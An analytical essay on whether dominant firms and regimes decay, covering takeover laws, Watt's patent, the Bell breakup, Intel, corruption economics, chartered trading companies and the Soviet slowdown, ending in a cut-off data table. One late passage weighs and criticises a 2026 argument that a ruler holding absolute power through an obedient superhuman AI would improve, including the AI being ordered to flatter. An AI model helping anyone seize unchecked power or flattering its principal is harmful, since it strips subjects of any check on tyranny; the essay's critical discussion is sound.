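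Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, objected that many of these firms already had protection. Thirty-eight states had strict takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively invalidated them in 1982, so managers were unusually safe in some of the "before" years. Some firms had their own defences, and a few had lobbied for the new laws. Karpoff and Wittry reproduced the basic results of eight other studies of the laws, which covered seven outcomes such as investment and debt. Once they allowed for these problems, four of the seven effects were no longer statistically significant.

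Plant productivity was not among the seven. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also found the same fall using only data from 1987 onwards, which largely addresses the concern about the older laws but not the one about lobbying. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* found that the damage was concentrated where competition was weak, but it relies on the same laws, so it isn't independent support.

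### Fewer owners, better reactors

American nuclear power seems to have become more efficient as its ownership became much more concentrated. For the industry's first four decades, regulated utilities ran it, and most owned only one or two reactors. From the late 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Three companies came to control about a third of nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. In a 2011 draft, they valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year.

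Deregulation and consolidation happened together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A company with a dozen reactors may learn to refuel them faster than a utility that does it once every year or two. But the new owners also sold their power in competitive wholesale markets, where they lost money whenever a reactor was down. Large companies can evidently be efficient under competitive pressure. A dominant actor would have the advantage of size but wouldn't face that pressure, so it is unclear from this case how efficient it would be.

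### Was the waste growing?

The iron mines were wasteful for years without getting noticeably worse. Their output per hour showed little trend in the decade before the Brazilian offers, presumably because welders waiting for pipefitters wasted about as much time in 1979 as in 1970. The takeover laws may also have caused a single drop in productivity rather than a continuing decline. Productivity was 1.8 places lower in the ranking one year after a law passed and 2.2 places lower from the second year on, but the difference between these two figures is well within the margin of error.

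Sugar is the clearest case of waste that grew. The acreage quotas put production in efficient places in 1934, but they stayed fixed while the best places to make sugar changed. If another 1% of all production had ended up in the wrong place each year, 40% would have been in the wrong place by 1974. The waste could grow without anyone becoming lazier or more corrupt, because the fixed rules became more costly as conditions changed and the people who benefited from them had no reason to update them.

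American iron ore and cement producers had lower production costs than their foreign competitors in the early 1950s but higher costs by the 1980s. Schmitz attributes some of this change to unions' success in raising wages and to low productivity under monopoly. But foreign producers could have caught up by becoming more efficient, even if American producers had not changed.

Waste alone did not end the protection in any of the three industries. The sugar cartel lost its political support when world prices soared in 1974. High costs made the iron mines easier to undercut, but their costs had been high for years before the collapse in steel production brought Brazilian ore into the Great Lakes market. The mines then cut costs enough to push the Brazilians back out, which was possible partly because they had been wasting so much.

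## What became of firms that controlled a key technology?

Ore and sugar were old products, and most of the waste in making them came from work rules and quotas. A company that controls a newer technology can also do damage by failing to improve it or by stopping others from improving it. Three such companies lost control in different ways. James Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, an antitrust settlement broke up the American telephone monopoly in 1984, and Intel lost its lead in chip manufacturing to a competitor in the late 2010s.

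### Boulton and Watt

Early steam engines mostly pumped water out of mines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke, which used a lot of coal. In 1769 Watt patented an improvement that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for the best Newcomen engines, 18 million for Watt's first pumping engines and 26 million for his mature design.

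Watt's engine kept improving while he and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, held the patent. They had good reason to improve it, because they charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. For example, a mine that would burn 1,000 bushels a month in a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million (foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal) would burn 500 in a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million, and would owe the partners the price of about 167 bushels. If they raised the duty to 27 million, the mine would burn 333 bushels and their royalty would rise to the price of about 222.

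Jonathan Hornblower developed a steam engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders, but Boulton and Watt refused to license their patent and obstructed his work. Their patent was broad enough to cover any engine with a separate condenser. Some mine owners in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, hired local engineers to build "pirate" engines anyway, and a long legal dispute followed. The courts upheld the patent in 1799, a year before it expired.

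Boldrin and Levine, in *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, argue that Watt's use of the law set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Cambridge University Press' *James Watt* (2009) repeats their figures that Britain added 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. These figures alone don't show that the patent slowed the spread of steam engines. The two averages would differ by about as much if the yearly additions had grown steadily by 5 to 6% a year, with no change when the patent expired in 1800.

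The argument against Watt's patent is strongest for high-pressure engines, which engineers developed only after the patent had expired. Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied that Boldrin and Levine had distorted the historical record. Selgin and Turner (2011) later accepted that these engines came after the patent expired, but attributed the delay to other causes, including a common belief that high-pressure steam was too dangerous. They suggested that the patent may even have helped, because it gave the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to revive a method that people thought obsolete. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* also rejects the claim that the patent delayed industrialisation.

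Events in Cornwall after 1800 give some support to each side. The mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt, but the engines they had did not improve. According to Nuvolari, mine owners were happy to be free of the royalties and neglected both maintenance and new designs for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design and duty of each engine, so that everyone could see which ones worked best. At about the same time, Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and let others copy it. An engineer writing in 1844 reported that average duty had risen since 1821 from 28 million to over 50 million, and that the duty of the best engines had risen from 47 million to over 100 million.

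Cornish mine owners and engineers had unusual reasons to share what they knew. Many owners held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers moved from job to job, and good engine performance figures in the monthly report helped them get hired. They rarely took out patents, receiving only 14 of the 873 British steam engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852.

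Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent seriously harmed innovation, and Hornblower's experience is direct evidence that it stopped some useful work. But the decade of neglect after the patent ended makes it hard to believe that the patent was the main obstacle. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, also found that the high-pressure engine was slow to spread beyond Cornwall, even though engineers discussed its fuel savings straight away. The patent probably delayed some improvements to the engine, but it seems unlikely to have delayed the whole industrial revolution by ten or twenty years.

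Nothing in this record looks like decay. The partners' engines got better, they won in court, and their control ended on the date Parliament had set when it extended the patent. The one long decline came after the 1850s, when average duty in Cornwall slowly fell, but there was no monopoly then. Copper mining was shrinking, and Nuvolari finds that engines improved mainly when the mines were investing.

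### The Bell System

AT&T, which ran most American telephones, was much larger. In 1974 it and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, employed a million people and had revenue equal to 1.7% of US GDP, compared with 1.3% for Apple in 2020. Watzinger and Schnitzer put Bell's share of both local and long-distance service at over 85% in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). Bell's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment.

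Researchers at Bell Labs, the Bell telephone monopoly's laboratory, invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and work done there has won nine Nobel Prizes. This is far more innovation than the replacement effect would suggest for a secure monopolist. It may be partly because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a fixed return on its capital, so it had little to gain by cutting research. Bell's research spending stayed at 2 to 3% of revenue from 1966 to 1982.

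Bell's service was not obviously getting worse either. According to figures collected in *Productivity and Price Caps in Telecommunications*, its productivity rose by about 4% a year between 1975 and 1979, compared with about 1% for American business as a whole. The Bell figures come from the company's own study and from testimony in the antitrust case, so they may overstate the growth. Communications technology was also improving quickly, and a better-run company might have gained more from it. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for Bell's productivity to have been falling.

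AT&T was much less welcoming to inventions that threatened its existing business. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. The local Bell companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. The internet now runs on packet switching, which splits a message into small blocks that travel separately through a network. When Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, proposed it in the 1960s, AT&T's engineers told him it could not work, and the company declined to build it.

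The government first tried to break up Bell in 1949, when it sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against the suit, and in 1956 the government settled and let Bell keep Western Electric. Under the settlement, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

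Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used this settlement to test whether Bell's patents had been holding back other inventors. Because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, they counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents belonging to others that had the same year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups gained citations at the same rate until 1954, the year Bell offered to license its patents. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and from young, small companies.

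General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which could already use Bell's patents under older agreements, did not start citing them more. This suggests that the rise in citations was not simply due to Bell's fields becoming more popular.

All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, where more than half of the patents were mainly used. A new maker of telephone equipment could now copy Bell's inventions, but it would still have had almost no customers, because the local Bell companies bought from Western Electric. Bell's hold on that market evidently depended more on owning those local companies than on its patents.

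The government sued AT&T again in 1974. The Defense Department again objected, but this time William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to settle for less than a breakup. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, and in 1984 they became seven independent businesses that could buy equipment from anyone.

To measure the effect on invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 related fields in which it had not. Patenting by American inventors followed similar trends in both groups until the announcement. Afterwards, Bell's fields produced 19% more patents a year than the comparison implied, or about 1,065 extra patents. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 31%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

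Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6%, which suggests that the increase in patents partly reflected more invention, and not only companies patenting more because they faced new competitors. Patents also covered a wider range of technologies, as the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent in a given year rose by 7%. This suggests that even an excellent laboratory had been exploring fewer approaches than many separate companies would.

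Bell's own patenting fell by 24% relative to a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched it before the breakup. I trust this figure less than the others because IBM makes up nearly half of the mix, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced Bell's breakup. IBM may have had its own reasons to patent more after that. Bell's successors produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a similar benchmark implied, up from a pre-breakup level of about 42 a year. Watzinger and Schnitzer take this increase as a sign that the replacement effect had been holding Bell back.

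The breakup also changed who made telephone equipment. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% by 1986. Some of the new suppliers were foreign. Noam reports in *Issues of International Trade* that American trade in equipment such as telephones went from a surplus of $275 million in 1982 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988.

Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, used records of individual plants to study how deregulation affected productivity. Productivity grew faster afterward, mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants. In a 1992 draft, they reported that the average plant was not improving any faster than before. For example, if one plant makes 10 telephones an hour per worker and another makes 20, an industry with half its workers in each averages 15.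 Moving workers so that 80% are in the better plant raises the average to 18, even though neither plant has become more productive.

Schmitz found the opposite in iron mines, as did Backus in concrete. In both industries, most of the gain came from improvements inside the plants that stayed open. The waste in telephone equipment was more like the sugar cartel's, since guaranteed orders probably kept weak plants in business. More effort from managers and workers would not have fixed it, because the problem was who got the orders.

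### Intel

Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel in 1968, as saying that the 1949 lawsuit against Bell allowed independent chip makers "to really get started". Intel went on to make the processors in most of the world's personal computers and servers, and for decades it could usually fit more transistors on a chip than any other company. Its position was never as secure as Bell's, because AMD sold compatible processors and other companies could build better factories without Intel's permission.

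The first shift Intel missed was to phones. It turned down Apple's request to make the processor for the original iPhone. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, later said that Apple had offered less than Intel's forecast cost, that the forecast was wrong, and that sales were about a hundred times what anyone had expected. This seems more like a bad estimate than complacency, though a company with thinner profits might have been more willing to take the risk.

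The phone business went largely to companies that designed their own chips and paid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC could spread the cost of each new manufacturing process over many customers, whereas Intel's factories made chips almost entirely for Intel. Intel then fell behind in manufacturing too. It introduced its "14-nanometre" process in 2014 and planned the next one for about two years later, but did not make chips in volume with it until 2019. TSMC had begun making comparable chips in 2018. AMD, which used TSMC's factories, took customers from Intel, and Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its own computers in 2020. Intel also missed the boom in AI chips, which Nvidia led.

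Of the three companies, Intel comes closest to decay in the strict sense, because it got slower at what it had done best. Some of the delay came from physics, since each generation of chips is harder to make than the last, but TSMC faced the same difficulty and overcame it sooner.

By 2025 Intel needed money to build factories that would make chips for other companies. It had received only $2.2 billion of the large grants it had won under a 2022 law subsidising American chip making. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on documents from a shareholder lawsuit. In August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Within two weeks, officials were asking for a stake in the company, and one of them warned that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict.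 The government got 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, all of it from grants Intel had already won.

The rescue partly resembles the soft budget constraint. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that the original grants depended on milestones such as finishing a factory, and that the deal dropped these conditions for $5.7 billion of the money. But the deal also left existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Intel has also had to convince private investors to buy new shares, which raised $23 billion in 2026.

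Intel (2026) reported revenue of $16.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 21% more than a year earlier. Sales for personal computers fell 5%, but sales to data centres rose 78%, partly because companies running AI agents need ordinary processors as well as Nvidia's chips. Intel's shares fell by more than a quarter the next day because it had forecast a weak fourth quarter. The government's stake was still worth about $27 billion at the start of December.

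Intel's factories are improving but have not caught up commercially. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reports large savings on 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process. The manufacturing business still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Tan says about 70% of the chips made with 18A now work, after figures he called "horrible" when he arrived in March 2025. In November he announced the first outside customer for the process, but Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the deal, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). Most of the factories' $6.7 billion in quarterly revenue still comes from Intel itself.

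### What each position rested on

Only Intel lost its position to competitors. It had led by making better chips than anyone else, so it became vulnerable once another company made better ones. TSMC did not need Intel's patents, factories or customers to get started, and Intel could not stop phone makers from hiring TSMC.

Boulton and Watt's patent and Bell's wires into people's homes let each firm keep better products off the market, so falling behind would have hurt them much less than it hurt Intel. Whether they were falling behind hardly affected how long their control lasted. Parliament had set the date when Watt's patent would expire. For Bell, 35 years passed between the first lawsuit and the breakup, and the company was inventing a great deal at the start and end of that period. It lost its local companies because its rivals complained, the government sued, and an official named Baxter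 refused to back down. If he had given in to the Defense Department, as his predecessors did in 1956, Bell might have kept those companies for many more years without being any better run.

Both of those endings required a legislature or a court that the company did not control. A government with no rivals would face no such check, and a company that had captured its government might not either. Either could still decline as Intel did, by misjudging a new market or struggling with a hard technical problem. But Intel lost its lead through those mistakes because TSMC could take the orders. Without another manufacturer, Apple and AMD would have had to wait until 2019 for Intel's next process.

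## When does concentrated control become corrupt?

Intel's managers misjudged the phone market and Bell's managers kept an answering machine secret, but these decisions were bad rather than corrupt. Corruption can drain an organisation even when its managers are competent. Officials of a dominant actor have especially good opportunities for corruption, since a permit or a cargo of spices is worth more when nobody else can supply it. But a dominant actor also has more rent with which to pay its officials well and monitor them.

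### The price of an honest official

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, treated taking a bribe as a gamble in which the official gains money now and risks losing the job later. An employer can therefore discourage bribery by paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing anyone it catches.

Take a harbour inspector who earns $50,000 a year, could earn $40,000 in another job, and has ten years left before retirement. Ignoring interest, dismissal would cost the inspector $100,000. If the employer discovers one bribe in five, taking a bribe costs $20,000 on average, and the inspector does better by refusing anything smaller. More generally, honesty pays as long as

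bribe < chance of detection × yearly pay premium × years left in the job.

Higher pay can make up for poor monitoring, but it gets expensive. If the employer discovered only one bribe in twenty, it would have to pay a premium of $40,000 a year instead of $10,000 to deter the same bribes. The threat of dismissal also weakens near retirement. With one year left, the inspector has only $10,000 to lose, so any bribe above $2,000 is tempting. Becker and Stigler proposed a pension that officials lose if they are dismissed.

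They also proposed paying enforcers by results. A smuggler who faces a $10,000 fine will pay up to $10,000 to escape it. An inspector who keeps the fines has no reason to accept less, so the two cannot agree on a bribe. To discourage false accusations, they proposed that an inspector who lost a case should pay the accused person's legal costs.

The formula applies whether or not an organization has rivals. A monopoly's permits may attract larger bribes, but the same rent that makes them valuable can pay for a larger premium. If the monopoly is also the only employer in its field, dismissed officials will struggle to find similar work, so dismissal is a greater threat at the same wage. A dominant actor's officials could therefore be more honest than those of a competitive firm with thin profits.

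However, detection depends on someone wanting to catch the inspector. A supervisor who takes a share of the bribes will ignore them, and the person at the top has no supervisor. The formula doesn't imply that corruption grows every year, but it could grow if supervisors gradually joined in, because each one who did would lower the chance of detection for everyone below.

### One bribe-taker or many

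Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argued that the damage from bribery depends on how officials divide power among themselves. In a hypothetical town, 120 people would open a shop if permits were free, and every $100 in bribes deters one of them. An official who controls all the permits makes the most money by charging $6,000 per shop. Sixty shops open, and the official collects $360,000.

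If the fire and health departments each issue a permit that every shop needs, and they set their bribes separately, each ends up charging $4,000. Shopkeepers pay $8,000 in total, only 40 shops open, and the two departments together collect $320,000. With five departments, each would charge $2,000. The total would rise to $10,000 per shop, only 20 shops would open, and the departments would together collect $200,000.

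Everyone loses from the lack of coordination, including the officials. When the fire department raises its bribe, some people give up on opening a shop, and the health department also loses the bribes they would have paid. The fire department ignores that loss, but an official in charge of both permits would take it into account.

The result reverses if several officials can issue the same permit. Shopkeepers will go to whichever official asks for the smallest bribe, so the officials will undercut each other until the bribe is close to zero. Dividing power reduces bribery when people can choose between officials and increases it when they need approval from all of them.

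Shleifer and Vishny used this to explain why bribery became so damaging in Russia after communism. The Communist Party had kept its officials from charging whatever they liked. After it fell, an investor might have to bribe several ministries and local authorities, any of which could later demand more. They concluded that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. A regime with no challenger can still be weak in this sense if its departments each set their own bribes.

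They also argued that bribery does more harm than a tax that raises the same amount, because officials have to hide it. A ministry that buys ordinary trucks at twice the list price is easy to catch, so corrupt officials will prefer specially designed trucks, which have no list price, even if ordinary ones would do the job better.

Who loses the money also matters. Say an importer owes $100 in customs duty. The customs officer might demand $130 and pass on the $100, which gives the importer a reason to complain. Or the officer might take $60 and report no import. Both then gain at the government's expense, and neither will report the other. Honest importers, who still pay $100, will find it hard to compete.

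This second kind of bribe takes money directly from the dominant actor, so its growth would be decay in the strict sense. But if a ruler collects the bribes personally, as the single official in the town did, they work much like a tax that hurts the shopkeepers and gives the ruler what he wants.

### The Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company, or VOC, held the Dutch monopoly on trade with Asia from 1602 until the end of the eighteenth century. By Becker and Stigler's formula, it should have been very corrupt, because it paid low salaries and its directors in the Netherlands were months away by ship from most of what they had to supervise. One seventeenth-century traveller reported that people generally believed nobody went to Asia just for the monthly pay. According to *Private Trade and Elite Privilege* (2010), historians commonly hold that everyone in the company traded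 for themselves in goods that only the company was supposed to trade.

The Dutch later joked that the company's initials stood for *Vergaan Onder Corruptie*, "perished under corruption". In *Keeping corruption at bay*, Sur (2019) sees little truth in the claim that illegal trade increased in particular years, because the company kept changing what it counted as illegal. Sur explains that historians found the story of corruption convincing because the directors passed one resolution after another against illegal trade, which looks like a response to a growing problem.

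*In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) attributes the Dutch East India Company's decline mainly to changes outside the company. As the Mughal and Safavid empires collapsed, trade became more dangerous and the company had to spend more on soldiers. English and French competitors pushed up the price of Indian cloth. Tea, coffee and textiles also became more important than spices, the trade in which its monopoly was strongest.

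The company also never increased its original share capital of 6.5 million guilders. It relied on short-term loans, which it paid off when the fleet came home, and over the eighteenth century these loans became a permanent part of its finances. When war with England stopped its ships from 1780 to 1784, it could not pay its debts. Another war in the 1790s bankrupted it.

Nierstrasz adds that corruption seems to have been no worse, in relative terms, in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth, when the company was thriving. If so, rising corruption did not cause the decline, but constant corruption could still have contributed. A company that loses 10 guilders in every 100 to its employees can carry on for a long time if it would otherwise make a profit of 30, but not if competition and war cut that profit to 8.

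The evidence that corruption did not rise is also weak. The company's books in Asia often did not match what was in its warehouses, and its directors lacked the accounting skills to work out what was going on. Employees destroyed letters about their private dealings. When one senior official died, his executor asked a friend to destroy all their correspondence to protect the dead man's reputation.

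It is unclear how much of the private trade was a loss to the company. Nierstrasz argues that the company used it in place of proper salaries, and that employees' private fortunes helped to finance company business. As the company ran short of capital from the 1740s, it relaxed its restrictions on private trade. It also began to demand a quarter to a half of what newly promoted employees expected to make in their first year, and printed lists showed how much each post brought in. Once an employer takes a share of such income, it is hard to separate corruption from pay. Some of the private trade that people blamed for the company's decline was a response to that decline.

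Employees of the English East India Company took even more while the company was growing into an empire. George Pigot, a governor of Madras, made £300,000, much of it from an Indian ruler whose lands the English had restored. English officials got rich largely by extorting money from Indians, which cost the company less than stealing its cargo would have. Still, the company's growth makes it hard to argue that a powerful company must fall when its employees enrich themselves on a huge scale.

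### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, which received an English monopoly on the fur trade around Hudson Bay in 1670, also had managers who were hard to supervise, because they worked an ocean away from London and handled small, valuable goods. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1990) argues that the company controlled them through its contracts, its monitoring and the social life of its trading posts, although historians had assumed that such companies could not control their staff. *Managing the Manager* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1993) fits a model of the problem to the company's records and estimates that managers could have done serious damage but that the company had them under control.

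*Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) reproduces a 1718 oath in which employees swore not to trade privately and to name anyone who did. The penalties were heavy. In 1776 John Agnew, a young surgeon, signed on for three years at £40 a year. If he broke the rules, he would lose any wages the company still owed him and pay another £80. If it owed him all three years' wages, he would lose £200, or five years' pay. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, his expected loss would then be £20, enough to outweigh the gain from any smaller private deal.

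From 1700 the company also let its employees trap animals in their spare time and keep half of what the skins sold for. For some this was a large part of their income. In 1725 the manager at Albany, one of the trading posts, made nearly £76 from skins on top of his £100 salary. But nobody in London could tell a skin that an employee had trapped from one he had bought illegally, so the scheme made cheating easier.

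In 1770 the company stopped paying officers for these skins and gave them higher salaries and a commission on the furs they sent home. Humphrey Marten, who was then in charge at Albany, confessed that he had been setting aside 250 to 300 marten skins a year. He said the new terms made such tricks unnecessary and handed over 300 skins. (In the same letter, he asked permission to bring his son to England.)

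The company's ship captains were also well paid. Broyles (1998), in *The Master's Measure*, found that between 1726 and 1736 they normally received £72 a year in wages and a £60 bonus, for about five months at sea. Good pay did not keep all of them honest. William Coats commanded company ships from at least 1727, and the directors dismissed him only in 1751, when they concluded that he had been systematically trading privately.

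Sometimes the directors knew about private trade and tolerated it. In 1688, after the French had taken the company's posts on James Bay, the directors told George Geyer, who ran Port Nelson, that they had received many complaints about beaver he was hiding for himself but would overlook all of it. Over the next few years they gave him three bonuses of £100. Stephen explains that they badly needed an experienced man to hold the post during the war. A company with no enemies could have dismissed Geyer, so rivals do not always make an organisation stricter with its own staff.

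It is hard to tell how much of the difference from the VOC was due to better management, because the Hudson's Bay Company had a much easier job preventing illegal trade. In the years Broyles studied, it sent at most three ships a year. An employee with illegal furs had to get them onto one of those ships and past the company's searches. VOC employees worked in many ports, among many other merchants, and could sell goods without sending them to Europe. The Hudson's Bay record shows that a monopoly can limit corruption for a century or more, at least where employees have few ways to get illegal goods out.

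### Does corruption grow with time in office?

Company records mostly identify people who were caught, so they are a poor guide to whether officials become more corrupt the longer they serve. Elected mayors offer a better test because researchers can compare similar towns whose mayors have served for different lengths of time.

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci, 2017) compares Italian towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. It also uses a reform that allowed some mayors to serve one term more than others. When mayors stayed longer, fewer firms bid for public works and the winning firm offered a smaller discount. Local firms won more often, and the same firms were more likely to win again. We would expect this if mayors and contractors gradually learned to collude. Mayors could also have kept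 choosing firms that had done good work, but that would not explain why fewer firms bid.

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used federal audits of towns chosen by lottery to compare mayors who could run again with mayors in their final term. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less. Because second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to steal, Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who had previous political experience, and still found a gap. Being able to run again reduced corruption most where the courts were least likely to punish it.

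Like the Brazilian mayors in their final term, a ruler whom nobody can remove would not have to face voters. But a ruler who expects to stay for decades has a reason to steal less than a mayor who leaves office next year, because the ruler will still be governing when the stolen road budget results in bad roads. The ruler's officials are more like the Italian mayors, since they too deal with the same contractors year after year. Regularly moving officials to new posts would limit these repeated dealings, but would waste what they know about their old posts.

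Trying too hard to stop corruption can also be wasteful. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti studied Italian public purchasing and attributed 83% of waste to inefficiency. They distinguished inefficiency from corruption by looking at who used a national catalogue of goods at prices negotiated in advance. Buyers who took kickbacks would avoid the catalogue, because its fixed prices left no room for kickbacks, while buyers who were bad at bargaining or stuck in red tape would be glad to use it. The public bodies that paid too much when buying on their own tended to use the catalogue, as inefficient buyers would.

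They also found that central government bodies paid at least 22% more than universities and health authorities, which had more freedom in how they bought things. Suppose $17 of every $100 of waste is corruption and $83 is inefficiency. New paperwork that ended all the corruption but increased the inefficiency by a quarter would raise the total to about $104. A controller who worries mainly about theft could easily make this mistake, because theft causes more scandal than slow paperwork does.

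### Does power change the person who holds it?

So far, this section has explained corruption by what officials gain from it. Lord Acton, an English historian, wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. In his view, power changes character, so a decent person who gained complete control would become worse.

Some experiments support him. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had volunteers play games for real money in which leaders decided how much they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that reduced the group's total payout. They did this more often when they had more followers or more options. Honest people took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power.

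Other results are less reliable. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to think about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. A third of the first group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12% of the second group. This became well-known evidence that power makes people ignore other points of view. But when *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated the test with students at many universities, the effect did not appear.

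Power may also bring out traits people already have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. In all of these experiments, the volunteers had far less power than a dictator or even a mayor, and they held it briefly, under rules that somebody else had set.

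History provides more extreme cases, but it is hard to separate the effects of power on rulers from what they did to get and keep it. This problem is the starting point for a 2026 argument about rulers served by obedient, superhuman AI. Its conclusion, contrary to Acton's, is that the struggle for power corrupts people and that completely secure power would probably improve them.

The argument starts from the claim that most people wish others well more than they wish them harm. Past rulers still did terrible things, mostly out of fear, greed or ignorance. Kings feared losing the throne because they might also lose their lives and families. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo because he wanted its rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

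A ruler with a loyal and superhumanly capable AI would have no rivals to fear and no need to take anything from anyone, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making every subject rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Most people in that position would become wiser and kinder over decades of living safely and hearing criticism that didn't threaten them. On this argument, the chance of a good or very good outcome is 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one is 1 to 10%. These figures are guesses, since nobody has held this kind of power.

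The main weakness is that security removes good pressures along with bad ones. Ordinary people behave decently largely because they need others, who can object, refuse to help or leave. A ruler who needs nobody loses that restraint as well as the fear. Evidence on how people behave when they become more secure is mixed. American managers whom the law protected from takeovers paid their workers more, while Brazilian mayors who no longer had to face voters stole more. Both groups still had to obey the law, so their behavior is weak evidence about a ruler who doesn't.

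The honest adviser may not help much either. A ruler can order an AI to be more flattering, just as past rulers filled their courts with people who agreed with them. According to the argument, the ruler would remember giving such a deliberate order and might be ashamed of it. But people often choose flattering company without shame, and someone who has just won absolute power may feel that the critics have already lost the debate.

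Any improvement in the ruler's character may also come too late. Whoever wins such a contest will probably have spent years fighting rivals, which makes people worse under the argument's own assumptions. If the ruler makes permanent decisions soon after winning, such as killing opponents or fixing the laws for good, later improvement won't undo them. And if the ruler is one of the few who never improve, no election or rival will end their rule, so a 5% chance of such a ruler would mean a 5% chance of permanent tyranny.

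Even if Acton was right that power tends to corrupt, a ruler who becomes crueller may still be just as good at getting what he wants, so his subjects would have no reason to expect his cruelty to weaken his control.

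## Did state monopolies and planned economies decay?

People often cite the Soviet Union as a dominant organisation that decayed until it fell. It had rivals abroad, but at home the state owned almost all industry, and nobody could openly compete with it. Stalin's successors were much less cruel than he was, but the economy they inherited grew more and more slowly. By the end of 1991 the economy was collapsing and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

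### The Soviet slowdown

Estimates of Soviet growth differ widely, but the three in Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002) all show a large slowdown, with the economy still growing in the early 1980s. The official figures put annual growth at 10.2% in the 1950s and 3.5% in the early 1980s. The CIA estimated 5.2% and 1.8%, and Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official statistics, estimated 7.2% and 0.6%.

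Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, tried to explain the slowdown by comparing output with the labour and capital (machines and buildings) that went into it. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, reproduces their figures, which are average percentage changes per year:

| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Productivity, standard method | Productivity, if machines replace workers poorly |
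|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–39 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 0.6 | – |
| 1940–49 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | – |
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
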